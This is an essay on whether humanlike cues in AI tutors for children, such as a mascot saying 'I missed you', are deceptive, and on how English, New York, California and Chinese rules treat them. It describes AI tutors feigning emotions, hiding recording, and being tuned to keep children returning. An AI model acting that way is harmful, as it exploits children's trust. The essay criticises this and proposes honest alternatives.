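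A maker could also argue that the child is deceiving herself, because children tend to see minds in things. This is a fair defence of cues that she has to interpret, such as a wave, where she decides for herself whether the tutor is pleased to see her. It doesn't cover "I missed you", because there the tutor claims the feeling outright and the child only believes what she was told.

### Whether the belief is false

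Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks the second step usually fails. He begins by separating three things that a machine can mislead people about:

| Danaher's term | What the machine misleads people about | Example from a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | The outside world | "Everyone else in your class has finished," when they haven't |
| Superficial state deception | A capacity or inner state that it lacks | "I missed you" |
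| Hidden state deception | A capacity or inner state that it has | The otter covers his ears while the microphone keeps recording |

Danaher thinks a lie about the outside world is as wrong from a machine as from a person. More unusually, he claims that superficial state deception is mostly not deception at all. Nobody can look into a friend's mind, so the friend's behaviour is the best evidence that the affection is real. If a robot behaves as richly and consistently, he argues, people are entitled to treat its affection as real too. This view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is about evidence for feelings, and he doesn't claim that feelings are only behaviour. Painted eyes still don't show that a robot can see, and a signal is deceptive if it conflicts with the rest of what the robot does.

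"I missed you" does badly even by this standard. A friend who missed the girl would probably greet her differently after a month than after ten minutes, but a scripted tutor may use the same line both times. And if the welcome screen says the tutor has no feelings, the greeting contradicts it.

I think Danaher's view goes wrong here, because a company could fix both problems by making the tutor sound sadder after longer absences and deleting the welcome screen. By Danaher's test, the affection would then look more genuine, even though the company had only faked it more thoroughly. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because the same behaviour can mean different things. People also ask what best explains the behaviour. In an exchange with other critics about the moral status of robots, Danaher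 accepted that inner states matter and that such explanations can count, but he still held that behaviour is sufficient evidence.

When a tutor says "I missed you," there is often a good explanation that doesn't depend on the program having feelings. A writer may have put the line in the script, or the company may have told a language model to greet returning pupils warmly. Even without that instruction, the model has learned from text in which people say they miss each other. This doesn't prove that the program feels nothing, but it does show that the sentence is very poor evidence of a feeling, which is all the second step requires.

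### What a friendly manner can hide

Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden capacities. In one example, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. He calls this betrayal, using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Friendly signals help build a thick relation, and the hidden camera is then used against the person who trusted those signals.

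Danaher admits an ironic consequence of his argument, which is that the recording counts as a special betrayal only if the robot's friendship was in some sense real. A school can reach the same verdict without believing the friendship was real. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty without being their friends, and Danaher suggests that robots' makers might owe users a similar professional duty. Such a duty would be appropriate for tutoring companies because a child can't be expected to read the privacy policy.

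He also recommends asking whose motives a signal serves. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a woman falls in love with a handsome man whose letters another man writes. Someone else also writes Ollie's lines, so "Just one more game!" may come from a teacher who thinks the girl needs practice or a manager who wants longer sessions.

### Belief and make-believe

The third step fails if the child knows that the tutor's feelings are part of an act. Coeckelbergh (2018) proposes thinking of such technology as stage magic, and asks whether the word "deception" is needed. On his account, the designer, machine and user create the illusion together. A twelve-year-old who laughs when Ollie claims to have practised fractions all night is willingly taking part in the act.

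Sharkey and Sharkey reply that this describes people who know something about robots better than it describes the very young. Splinter's *Let's look to magicians to better understand technological deception* points out that a magician's costumes, smoke and odd-looking props lead the audience to expect a trick. A tutor gives a child no such cue if it uses the same friendly voice to tell her that 2/4 equals 1/2 and that it missed her. She is supposed to believe the first statement, so she has little reason to treat the second as a game.

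Children can also take a machine more seriously than their answers suggest. Sharkey and Sharkey describe an experiment in which preschoolers gave similar answers about the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. School-age children who call a machine sad mostly seem to mean it, so a company shouldn't assume they are pretending.

In a middle case, someone knows that a machine is a machine but still can't bring herself to hurt it. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this partial deception and argues that people don't always enter into it willingly. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, think such reactions are automatic and don't depend on any false belief. If they are right, a girl who hesitates to close the laptop on Ollie may not be deceived about anything. A company that uses her hesitation to keep her there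 is still treating her badly, because it is pressuring her.

### What the maker could have foreseen

Sorell and Draper also require an intention to create false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey disagree and focus on the one who is deceived. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, although the viceroy does not intend to deceive them. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and will give up their own bed for it, although the toymaker surely never intended this.

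These examples show that deception can happen without intent, but not that anyone is to blame for it. To judge blame, Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether the developers and sellers should have foreseen a harmful deception. Sparrow similarly thinks it may be wrong to sell a robot pet if its maker can foresee the delusion, even without intending it.

Language models complicate this because they can produce lines that nobody wrote. Suppose a company never scripted "I missed you", but the line turns up in 40 of 10,000 test conversations. That result removes any excuse the company might have had. A company that tries two greetings and keeps the one that brings more children back is even more to blame, since it may be profiting from the false belief.

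### Harm, or a wrong without harm

Sparrow thinks a relationship built on an illusion is bad even if it is pleasant. He imagines a bedridden old person connected to a machine that simulates parties and skiing trips, and thinks few people would find this a satisfactory answer to loneliness. He also thinks people have a duty to see the world accurately, but it is odd to demand this of a seven-year-old, who wrongs no one by believing in the tooth fairy. It makes more sense to put the duty on the adults. Parents present a tutor to their child as something that tells her the truth, and a company that uses this trust to give her a false belief about the tutor has wronged her, whether or not she finds out.

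Sparrow's criticism was narrower than people sometimes suppose, since he had no objection to robots as entertaining toys. He wrote that My Real Baby, a doll that responded to how its owner treated it, didn't yet seem to raise any new ethical issue.

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects. They note that an optical illusion on paper is entertainment, but the same illusion painted on a road could make drivers crash. In their paper on robot nannies, they say that a robot's apparent mind becomes a harmful deceit when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate the robot. A mother who thinks the tutor understands her daughter may stop asking how the lessons are going.

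Other researchers doubt that the harm to children would be so great. *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, by Bryson, warns against exaggerating the threat. Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, expect children with part-time robot carers to remain attached mainly to people. An hour-long fractions lesson is also a much smaller part of a child's life than care by a robot nanny. Sharkey and Sharkey's own evidence includes Romanian orphanages and infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, and they acknowledge that the risks of robot companions are speculative. Harm is therefore the weakest part of the case against a tutor, and the misuse of trust is a stronger basis for the charge.

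Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on the maker, as with medicines, and prohibit sensitive uses until there is convincing evidence of benefit. That seems excessive for a text box that marks sums, but it is reasonable for a tutor's "I missed you", which has no known benefit to a lesson and can be deleted without loss.

A person can doubt that a humanlike tutor does harm and still want it to be honest about being a machine. Bryson also helped draft the *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), which came out of a 2010 meeting organised by two British research councils. The fourth principle rules out deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and says that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A second version, for the general public, says only that nobody should use the illusion of emotions to exploit such users, which would allow a harmless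 illusion.

According to the commentary, the drafters feared that once someone was attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge the family for them. They were happy for a robot to seem intelligent as long as its user could "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and they wondered about using bar codes or a public register. A register might help a parent, but a seven-year-old needs the tutor to answer truthfully when she asks. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics that robots' charisma was among the greatest moral hazards. The principles are guidance and have no legal force.

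### Six hard cases

A good account of deception should explain why people accept puppets but worry about companions. The verdicts here are judgements, not findings.

| Case | Belief at face value | Does the child hold it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puppet says it is hungry | The puppet wants food | Perhaps briefly, if she is very young | Pretence |
| A storybook narrator says "I was scared" | The narrator was scared | Only within the story | Pretence |
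| A tired teacher acts thrilled about fractions | The teacher is thrilled | Probably | Mild deception, usually acceptable |
| A toy says it is sleepy during a child's game | The toy is tired | Not while she controls the game | Pretence, with a risk |
| A voice tutor audibly breathes in | Something alive is speaking | Seldom consciously | Doubtful, and easy to avoid |
| A tutor says "I missed you" | The tutor wanted her back | Quite possibly, if she is young | Deception |

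Sharkey and Sharkey note that a child left alone with a puppet soon discovers that it does nothing. A robot nanny keeps moving and talking after the adult leaves, so the child never makes that discovery. A storybook narrator stops when the book closes. But if a tutor reads the story aloud and then says, in its own voice, that it was scared too, the fear is no longer just part of the story.

The teacher who pretends to be thrilled is the hardest case for the charge of deception, because the first four steps all seem to hold. She isn't thrilled, the class believes she is, and she means them to. *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots* notes that people fake emotions all the time, often with social benefits. One reason to judge tutors differently is that the teacher's act usually reflects real care. She may be bored by fractions, but she wants the children to learn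 them and would notice if one stopped coming. A tutor that says "I'm so proud of you" may have no such care. But a teacher who secretly disliked a child and told her "I missed you" would be doing much the same as the tutor. Most people would forgive the teacher, and perhaps they should be a little more forgiving of software too.

It matters who can end the game with the talking toy. If a girl says "Now you're awake and happy" and the toy answers that it is still sad, she no longer controls the pretence, and the exchange is no longer "only playing".

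A designer can keep a voice tutor's pauses, which give a child time to think, and remove the sound of breathing in, which suggests a body and adds nothing to the explanation. Turkle writes that some machines press "Darwinian" buttons, for example by making eye contact, and that this leads people to respond as though they were in a relationship. Breath sounds may have the same effect, even if the child never concludes that the tutor really breathes.

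### Whether "I have no feelings" claims too much

Sharkey and Sharkey state that robots have no feelings and won't have any in the foreseeable future. Sparrow says his argument would no longer hold if someone gave a robot a real personality. Danaher leaves the question of inner states open. Nobody has a test that could prove a language model feels nothing, so stating "I have no feelings" as fact overstates what anyone knows. Asking the model doesn't help, because a company can train it to give either answer. If a tutor did have feelings, denying them would be what Danaher calls hidden state deception.

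Narrower statements are easier to defend. A company can deny "I missed you" without a theory of consciousness, because an ordinary chatbot isn't waiting for a child between her messages. "I'm proud of you" is harder to rule out, since the program is running when it produces the words. The defensible objection to that claim is that nobody has good reason to believe it.

A tutor can simplify this for a seven-year-old, just as teachers tell young children that you can't take 5 from 3 and introduce negative numbers later. A simplification is fair if the child can correct it when she is older without feeling that somebody lied to her. "I wasn't sad while you were away" meets that standard, but "No computer could ever feel anything" may not.

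If the child asks whether the tutor has feelings at all, it could say, "I'm a computer program. The people who made me don't think I have feelings." This is true if the makers hold that view, and it tells the child whose view it is. With a twelve-year-old, the tutor could add, "There's no good evidence that I do, but people still argue about whether a computer ever could."

### A test for each cue

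A designer doesn't have to settle the philosophy to use it. For every humanlike cue, the designer can ask three questions:

1. What would a child believe if she took this at face value? If the belief is true, keep the cue.
2. If it is false, can this child tell that it is pretence? If she can, the cue is allowed, though it may still be distracting.
3. If she can't, does the lesson need it? If so, make the pretence obvious. If not, delete the cue or replace it with something true.

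Here is the test applied to a nine-year-old's lessons, including a French role play:

| Cue | Can she tell it is pretence? | Does the lesson need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie waves | Yes, he is a cartoon | No | Optional |
| "I used to mix these up too" | Perhaps not | It needs the reassurance, not the invented past | "Lots of people mix these up" |
| "I'm so proud of you" | Perhaps not | No | Say what she did right |
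| "I'm hungry too," says a French shopkeeper | Yes, if the tutor announces the game | Yes | Keep it, and say when the game is over |

Designers are most likely to get the second question wrong, because the pretence is obvious to them. They should put it to children, using the interview questions about pretending, and include the youngest likely users and some who are lonely. A small test can't give much reassurance. If none of 20 children sincerely believes that the tutor missed them, the true share could still be as high as 14%, or 1,400 of 10,000 users. When a lesson doesn't need the tutor to say it missed the child, deleting that line is much easier than proving that every child knows it is pretence.

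## Checking a design against the rules in force

Regulators have already made the decision for some cues. Ollie violates the official standards for products used in schools in England, and from 1 January 2027 Ollie's "I missed you" will almost certainly be illegal in New York. In California and China, the main rules apply only to systems that can act as companions, so a plain tutor may be exempt from duties that would apply to Ollie.

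| Place | Does it cover an AI tutor? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| England | Yes, if it is for use in schools or colleges | Official standards, last updated in January 2026 |
| New York | Almost certainly, if it uses generative AI | Law signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California | Only if it can meet a child's social needs | One law in force, with most of the newer duties starting on 1 July 2027 |
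| China | Only if it provides ongoing emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |

No court has yet interpreted the New York law or California's newer duties, so what follows is a reading of their wording. A company should have a lawyer check its own product.

### England: strict standards without fines

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out what AI products should do to be considered safe in English schools and colleges. It applies to any AI product that suppliers market or make available for educational settings, and lists personal tutors as an example. It does not appear to cover a tutor that parents buy only for use at home.

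The standards are guidance and carry no penalties of their own, although some overlap with data protection and equality law. A supplier that ignores the standards still risks losing sales, because schools can use them to decide what to buy.

The Department's rules on humanlike design are the most detailed of the four sets. The Department expects suppliers not to anthropomorphise their products or imply that they have emotions, consciousness or personhood. It asks for "function-based phrasing" in place of statements such as "I think", and it advises against names, avatars and characters that suggest a person. It also says suppliers should avoid "You can trust me", which is very close to Ollie's "Trust me, it works every time". Ollie's line also breaks a separate standard against showing unjustified confidence.

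The rules make an exception for roleplay that has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear visual boundary. The French shopkeeper who says "I'm hungry too" can therefore stay, as long as the roleplay has a time limit and the screen shows where it begins and ends.

Other standards affect how the tutor teaches. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the child has made a real attempt. It should set time limits by default, including a hard limit that only a teacher or administrator can lift, though the Department doesn't say how many minutes to allow. It should also tell the school's safeguarding lead about patterns that suggest emotional dependence, such as repeated greetings or reluctance to end a session.

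The Department expects products to record what learners type and what the system replies, which makes it harder to protect children's secrets because a supplier can't simply delete each conversation when the lesson ends. The supplier can keep that log separate from the tutor's memory and restrict it to authorised staff. Under the standards, the tutor may remember only what supports learning, and suppliers should report to teachers on children's emotional engagement without revealing what the children wrote.

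### New York: a companion law that covers tutors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul read from a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said that children would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

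The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A tutor built on a language model fits this description whether it looks like an otter or a text box. The law would probably not cover a robot that only follows a script, like most of those in the experiments with children, because it doesn't generate its responses.

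The law exempts customer service, a business's internal systems, and tools for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" that can't respond on any other topic. It has no exemption for education. A company might argue that a tutor limited to fractions gives technical assistance, but building a product on that argument would be risky.

The Business Council of New York State warned the legislature of this problem in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objecting that an earlier draft covered tutoring and homework tools in schools and libraries, along with apps for reading and language learning. The final law replaces that draft's term, "advanced chatbot", but its definition still seems to cover all of these.

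The law lists twelve features that companies may not provide to anyone under 18. Eight of them bear directly on how a tutor presents itself:

| Banned feature | What it could rule out in a tutor |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions | "I missed you", and perhaps Ollie himself |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "I'm your teacher" |
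| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | "I think fractions are fun" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're so clever!" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "How are you feeling today?" |
| Using health or personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking about Tuesday's spelling worry |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature | "Of course I'm real! I get sad when you go" |
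| Any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general bans by regulation | Not yet known |

The other four concern self-harm and drugs, secrecy and isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and sexual content.

The second row is awkward for any tutor, since teaching is a profession and teachers are authority figures. Even the label "AI tutor" might imply a professional relationship, so "Fractions practice" would be a safer name.

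The first row also creates a conflict with England. A tutor playing a French shopkeeper presents itself as a fictional human, and New York's law has no exception for roleplay. A company could instead have the tutor write a conversation between a shopkeeper and a customer for the child to complete. The tutor would be writing about a character without claiming to be one, which the law's wording seems to allow.

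A company can't defend a misleading line by showing that most children aren't fooled by it, because the law's definition of deceiving minors covers "credulous and unthinking minors".

Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, explains that the ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't confirmed, so the simplest course for a children's tutor is to leave the banned features out for everyone.

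The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each message separately, penalties could reach $1 million for a tutor that said "I missed you" to New York children 40 times in 10,000 conversations.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether such broad wording is a strength. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes the head of Common Sense Media, who called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) objected more strongly on behalf of the technology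 industry, arguing that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI, and that the law should protect only children under 13.

The critics are right that some of the list is vague. The law doesn't define "flattery", so a cautious company might remove useful feedback such as "You changed 1/2 into 2/4 correctly". But the ban on claiming human emotions is clear, and a tutor can obey it without losing anything it needs. Limiting the law to under-13s would exclude many of the adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang. It would be better for the attorney general to issue regulations, as the law allows, that give examples of acceptable praise and make an exception for educational roleplay.

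### California: the more humanlike the tutor, the more rules apply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions anthropomorphic features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Ollie fits it well, while "Fractions practice" probably doesn't.

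The law could still apply to a plain-looking tutor because of the word "capable". If a company builds a fractions lesson on a general language model, a lonely child may be able to chat with it every evening about her friends. A company that doesn't want its tutor to be covered should check what it does when a child tries this.

If a company knows that a user is a minor, the 2025 law requires it to tell them they are talking to AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Few children will study long enough in one session to see that reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

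A much more demanding law follows. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 10 September. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and document what it did about them. If children can use the chatbot, it must take reasonable measures to stop it from doing any of the following, among other things:

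- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- using excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context.

California's wording is easier to comply with than New York's. Praise such as "You changed 1/2 into 2/4 correctly," rather than "You're a genius!", is plainly proportionate. California also requires only "reasonable measures," which leaves room for a rare mistake by a company that has tested its tutor carefully, whereas New York's ban has no such qualification.

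By default, a child's session must end after an hour, and a child may spend no more than two hours a day with all of a company's companion chatbots. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations must also be off by default, though some stored chats are allowed from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory restriction doesn't cover information needed for a user's preferences, including "educational settings". A record that a child should start with easier problems may qualify, but a note about her parents' arguments would not.

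Adam's Law removes the existing three-hour reminders for minors without a delayed start. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so apparently neither the old reminders nor the new ones will be required in the first half of 2027. A responsible company would keep its reminders running during that time. The general duty to tell users that a chatbot isn't human, when they might reasonably think otherwise, continues throughout.

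Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of many of the duties. Independent audits begin by 2029 for existing products, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Until then, most small tutoring companies will have to assess their own risks without an auditor checking the result.

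Colleges and universities are exempt when they offer a chatbot only for educational use, but primary and secondary schools are not. A physical Ollie faces a more basic obstacle, a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16 that Newsom also signed, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

### China: teaching is exempt, but emotional companionship is not

China's measures took effect on 15 July, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. In a Japanese law firm's translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

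That definition leaves out most ordinary teaching. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists learning and education among the services that fall outside the measures if they don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes educational uses as exempt without mentioning that condition, which could lead a company to think that calling Ollie a tutor is enough. On the law firm's reading, a tutor that greets a child every day by saying how much it missed her could lose the exemption.

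A covered service may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. A tutor that calls itself a child's "big sister" would run a serious risk of breaking this rule. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) adds that services may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or encourage unsafe behaviour. Providers must also detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit addictive use.

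Five government bodies, including the public security ministry and the market regulator, jointly issued the measures. They based the measures on China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which carry their own penalties.

China and California give companies a reason to keep their tutors plain, because the design can determine whether the companion rules apply. In New York, a plain design helps a company comply with the law but doesn't exempt the tutor from it.

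### Rules from the companies that supply the models

A tutoring company also has to follow the terms of its language model's supplier. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people offline. A tutor saying "I'll always be here" fits poorly with encouraging offline support. At the time, Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, but it let other companies build products for minors on its models if they added safeguards.

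Suppliers can change these terms much faster than a legislature can change a law. A tutoring company should read the current terms before each release and retest its tutor whenever the supplier updates the model.

### One reply under four sets of rules

The girl finally gets 3/4, and Ollie tells her, "I'm so proud of you! I'll always be here." Each sentence raises a different problem, so it helps to check them separately:

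| Rules | "I'm so proud of you!" | "I'll always be here." |
|---|---|---|
| England | Fails, because it uses "I" and implies an emotion | Fails, because it tries to build a personal relationship |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Fails, because it suggests a human emotion | Very likely fails, because it implies a personal relationship |
| California, now | The companion law doesn't ban it | The companion law doesn't ban it |
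| California, from 1 July 2027, if Ollie counts as a companion | Fails, because it claims an emotion | Probably fails, because it encourages emotional reliance |
| China | One such remark in a lesson probably doesn't bring the tutor under the measures | Repeated promises might |

Removing "I" wouldn't make the reply compliant, because "Ollie is so proud of you!" still claims an emotion and "You'll always have Ollie" still promises a relationship. Adding "I'm an AI" wouldn't either, because England, New York and California all restrict such claims regardless of what the tutor discloses.

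A plain replacement is "Correct. You changed 1/2 into 2/4 before adding." It makes no claim about the tutor and praises something the girl did. It should satisfy all four sets of rules.

The rules are harder to apply to a discouraged child. When the girl typed "Wrong again. I'm so stupid", a kind and honest reply could begin "Getting two wrong in a row is frustrating". New York's rules should allow this, because she raised the subject and the tutor is answering her directly. England's are less clear, because the Department treats negative emotional language as a possible sign of distress, and it wants replies to distress to be "non-validating" and to direct the learner to human help. The Department probably means that a chatbot shouldn't endorse a child's harmful beliefs about herself, but read literally, the standard could also discourage a tutor from agreeing that mistakes are frustrating.

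A cautious supplier could leave out "That sounds frustrating," keep the correction and the question about quarters, and add "Your teacher can look at it with you too." This reply is a little less warm, so the supplier could ask the Department whether the omitted sentence is acceptable before removing every sentence like it.

### Whether "I" is really the problem

England's advice against using "I" is the most disputable part of the four regimes. The Department says its standards on emotional and social development are meant to reduce potential harm, including emotional dependence, and are a minimum that it may change as research develops. The purpose is reasonable, but the document gives no evidence that the pronoun itself contributes to dependence.

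The experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang can't supply that evidence, because it varied the use of "I" along with several other cues. The best direct test involved adults. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text with speech. The use of "I" led people to rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding speech made the system seem more humanlike overall and its information seem more accurate.

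If children respond as adults do, England's standards concentrate on the weaker cue. They discourage "I think" but don't mention synthetic voices, so a supplier could replace every "I" and still use a warm, natural voice that makes wrong answers more convincing. But a five-year-old who is still working out what a machine can do might read more into "I" than an adult does.

An experiment with children could separate the pronoun from the claim of emotion by using four versions of one remark:

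| | No emotion claimed | Emotion claimed |
|---|---|---|
| With "I" | "I can see that you found two quarters." | "I'm proud that you found two quarters." |
| Without "I" | "You found two quarters." | "This program is proud that you found two quarters." |

If children attribute feelings to the tutor mainly in the right-hand column, the emotional claim is responsible. If they do so mainly in the top row, the Department is right to worry about "I". Researchers could also have each version give a wrong answer and count how many children accept it. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 children in each of the two groups they compare. Most experiments on children and robots had far fewer participants, which helps explain why nobody has settled the question.

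Avoiding "I" takes little away from most of a lesson, because good feedback is about the fractions. "3/8 is less than a half" is shorter and clearer than "I think 3/8 is less than a half". A school can also check the rule easily by searching a script for "I", whereas deciding whether a sentence implies agency takes judgement.

Removing first-person wording can do harm when the tutor is unsure. If a supplier deletes "I think" from "I think the answer is 3/4", the tutor sounds certain and the child loses a useful warning. The replacement should keep the doubt and offer a check, as in "This answer may be wrong. Draw the quarters and count them."

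The other case is when a child asks what the tutor is. The English standards discourage "I'm a real computer program, but I'm not alive" because it uses "I", even though the standards are meant to help children understand what that sentence says. "This is a computer program. It isn't alive, and it doesn't get sad" follows the standards, but a young child may not realise that "it" is the thing she has been talking to. The Department's own example, "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", would be even harder for her to understand.

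The Department could fix this by allowing "I" in truthful statements about what the system is and what it can't do. California's approach is better on this point because it targets claims of emotion, consciousness and special understanding and doesn't restrict the pronoun. Until the English standards change, a supplier to schools there should follow them in lessons and test the product's description of itself on the youngest pupils who will use it. If they don't understand "this program", the supplier should show the school the results and ask it to allow "I" in that description only.
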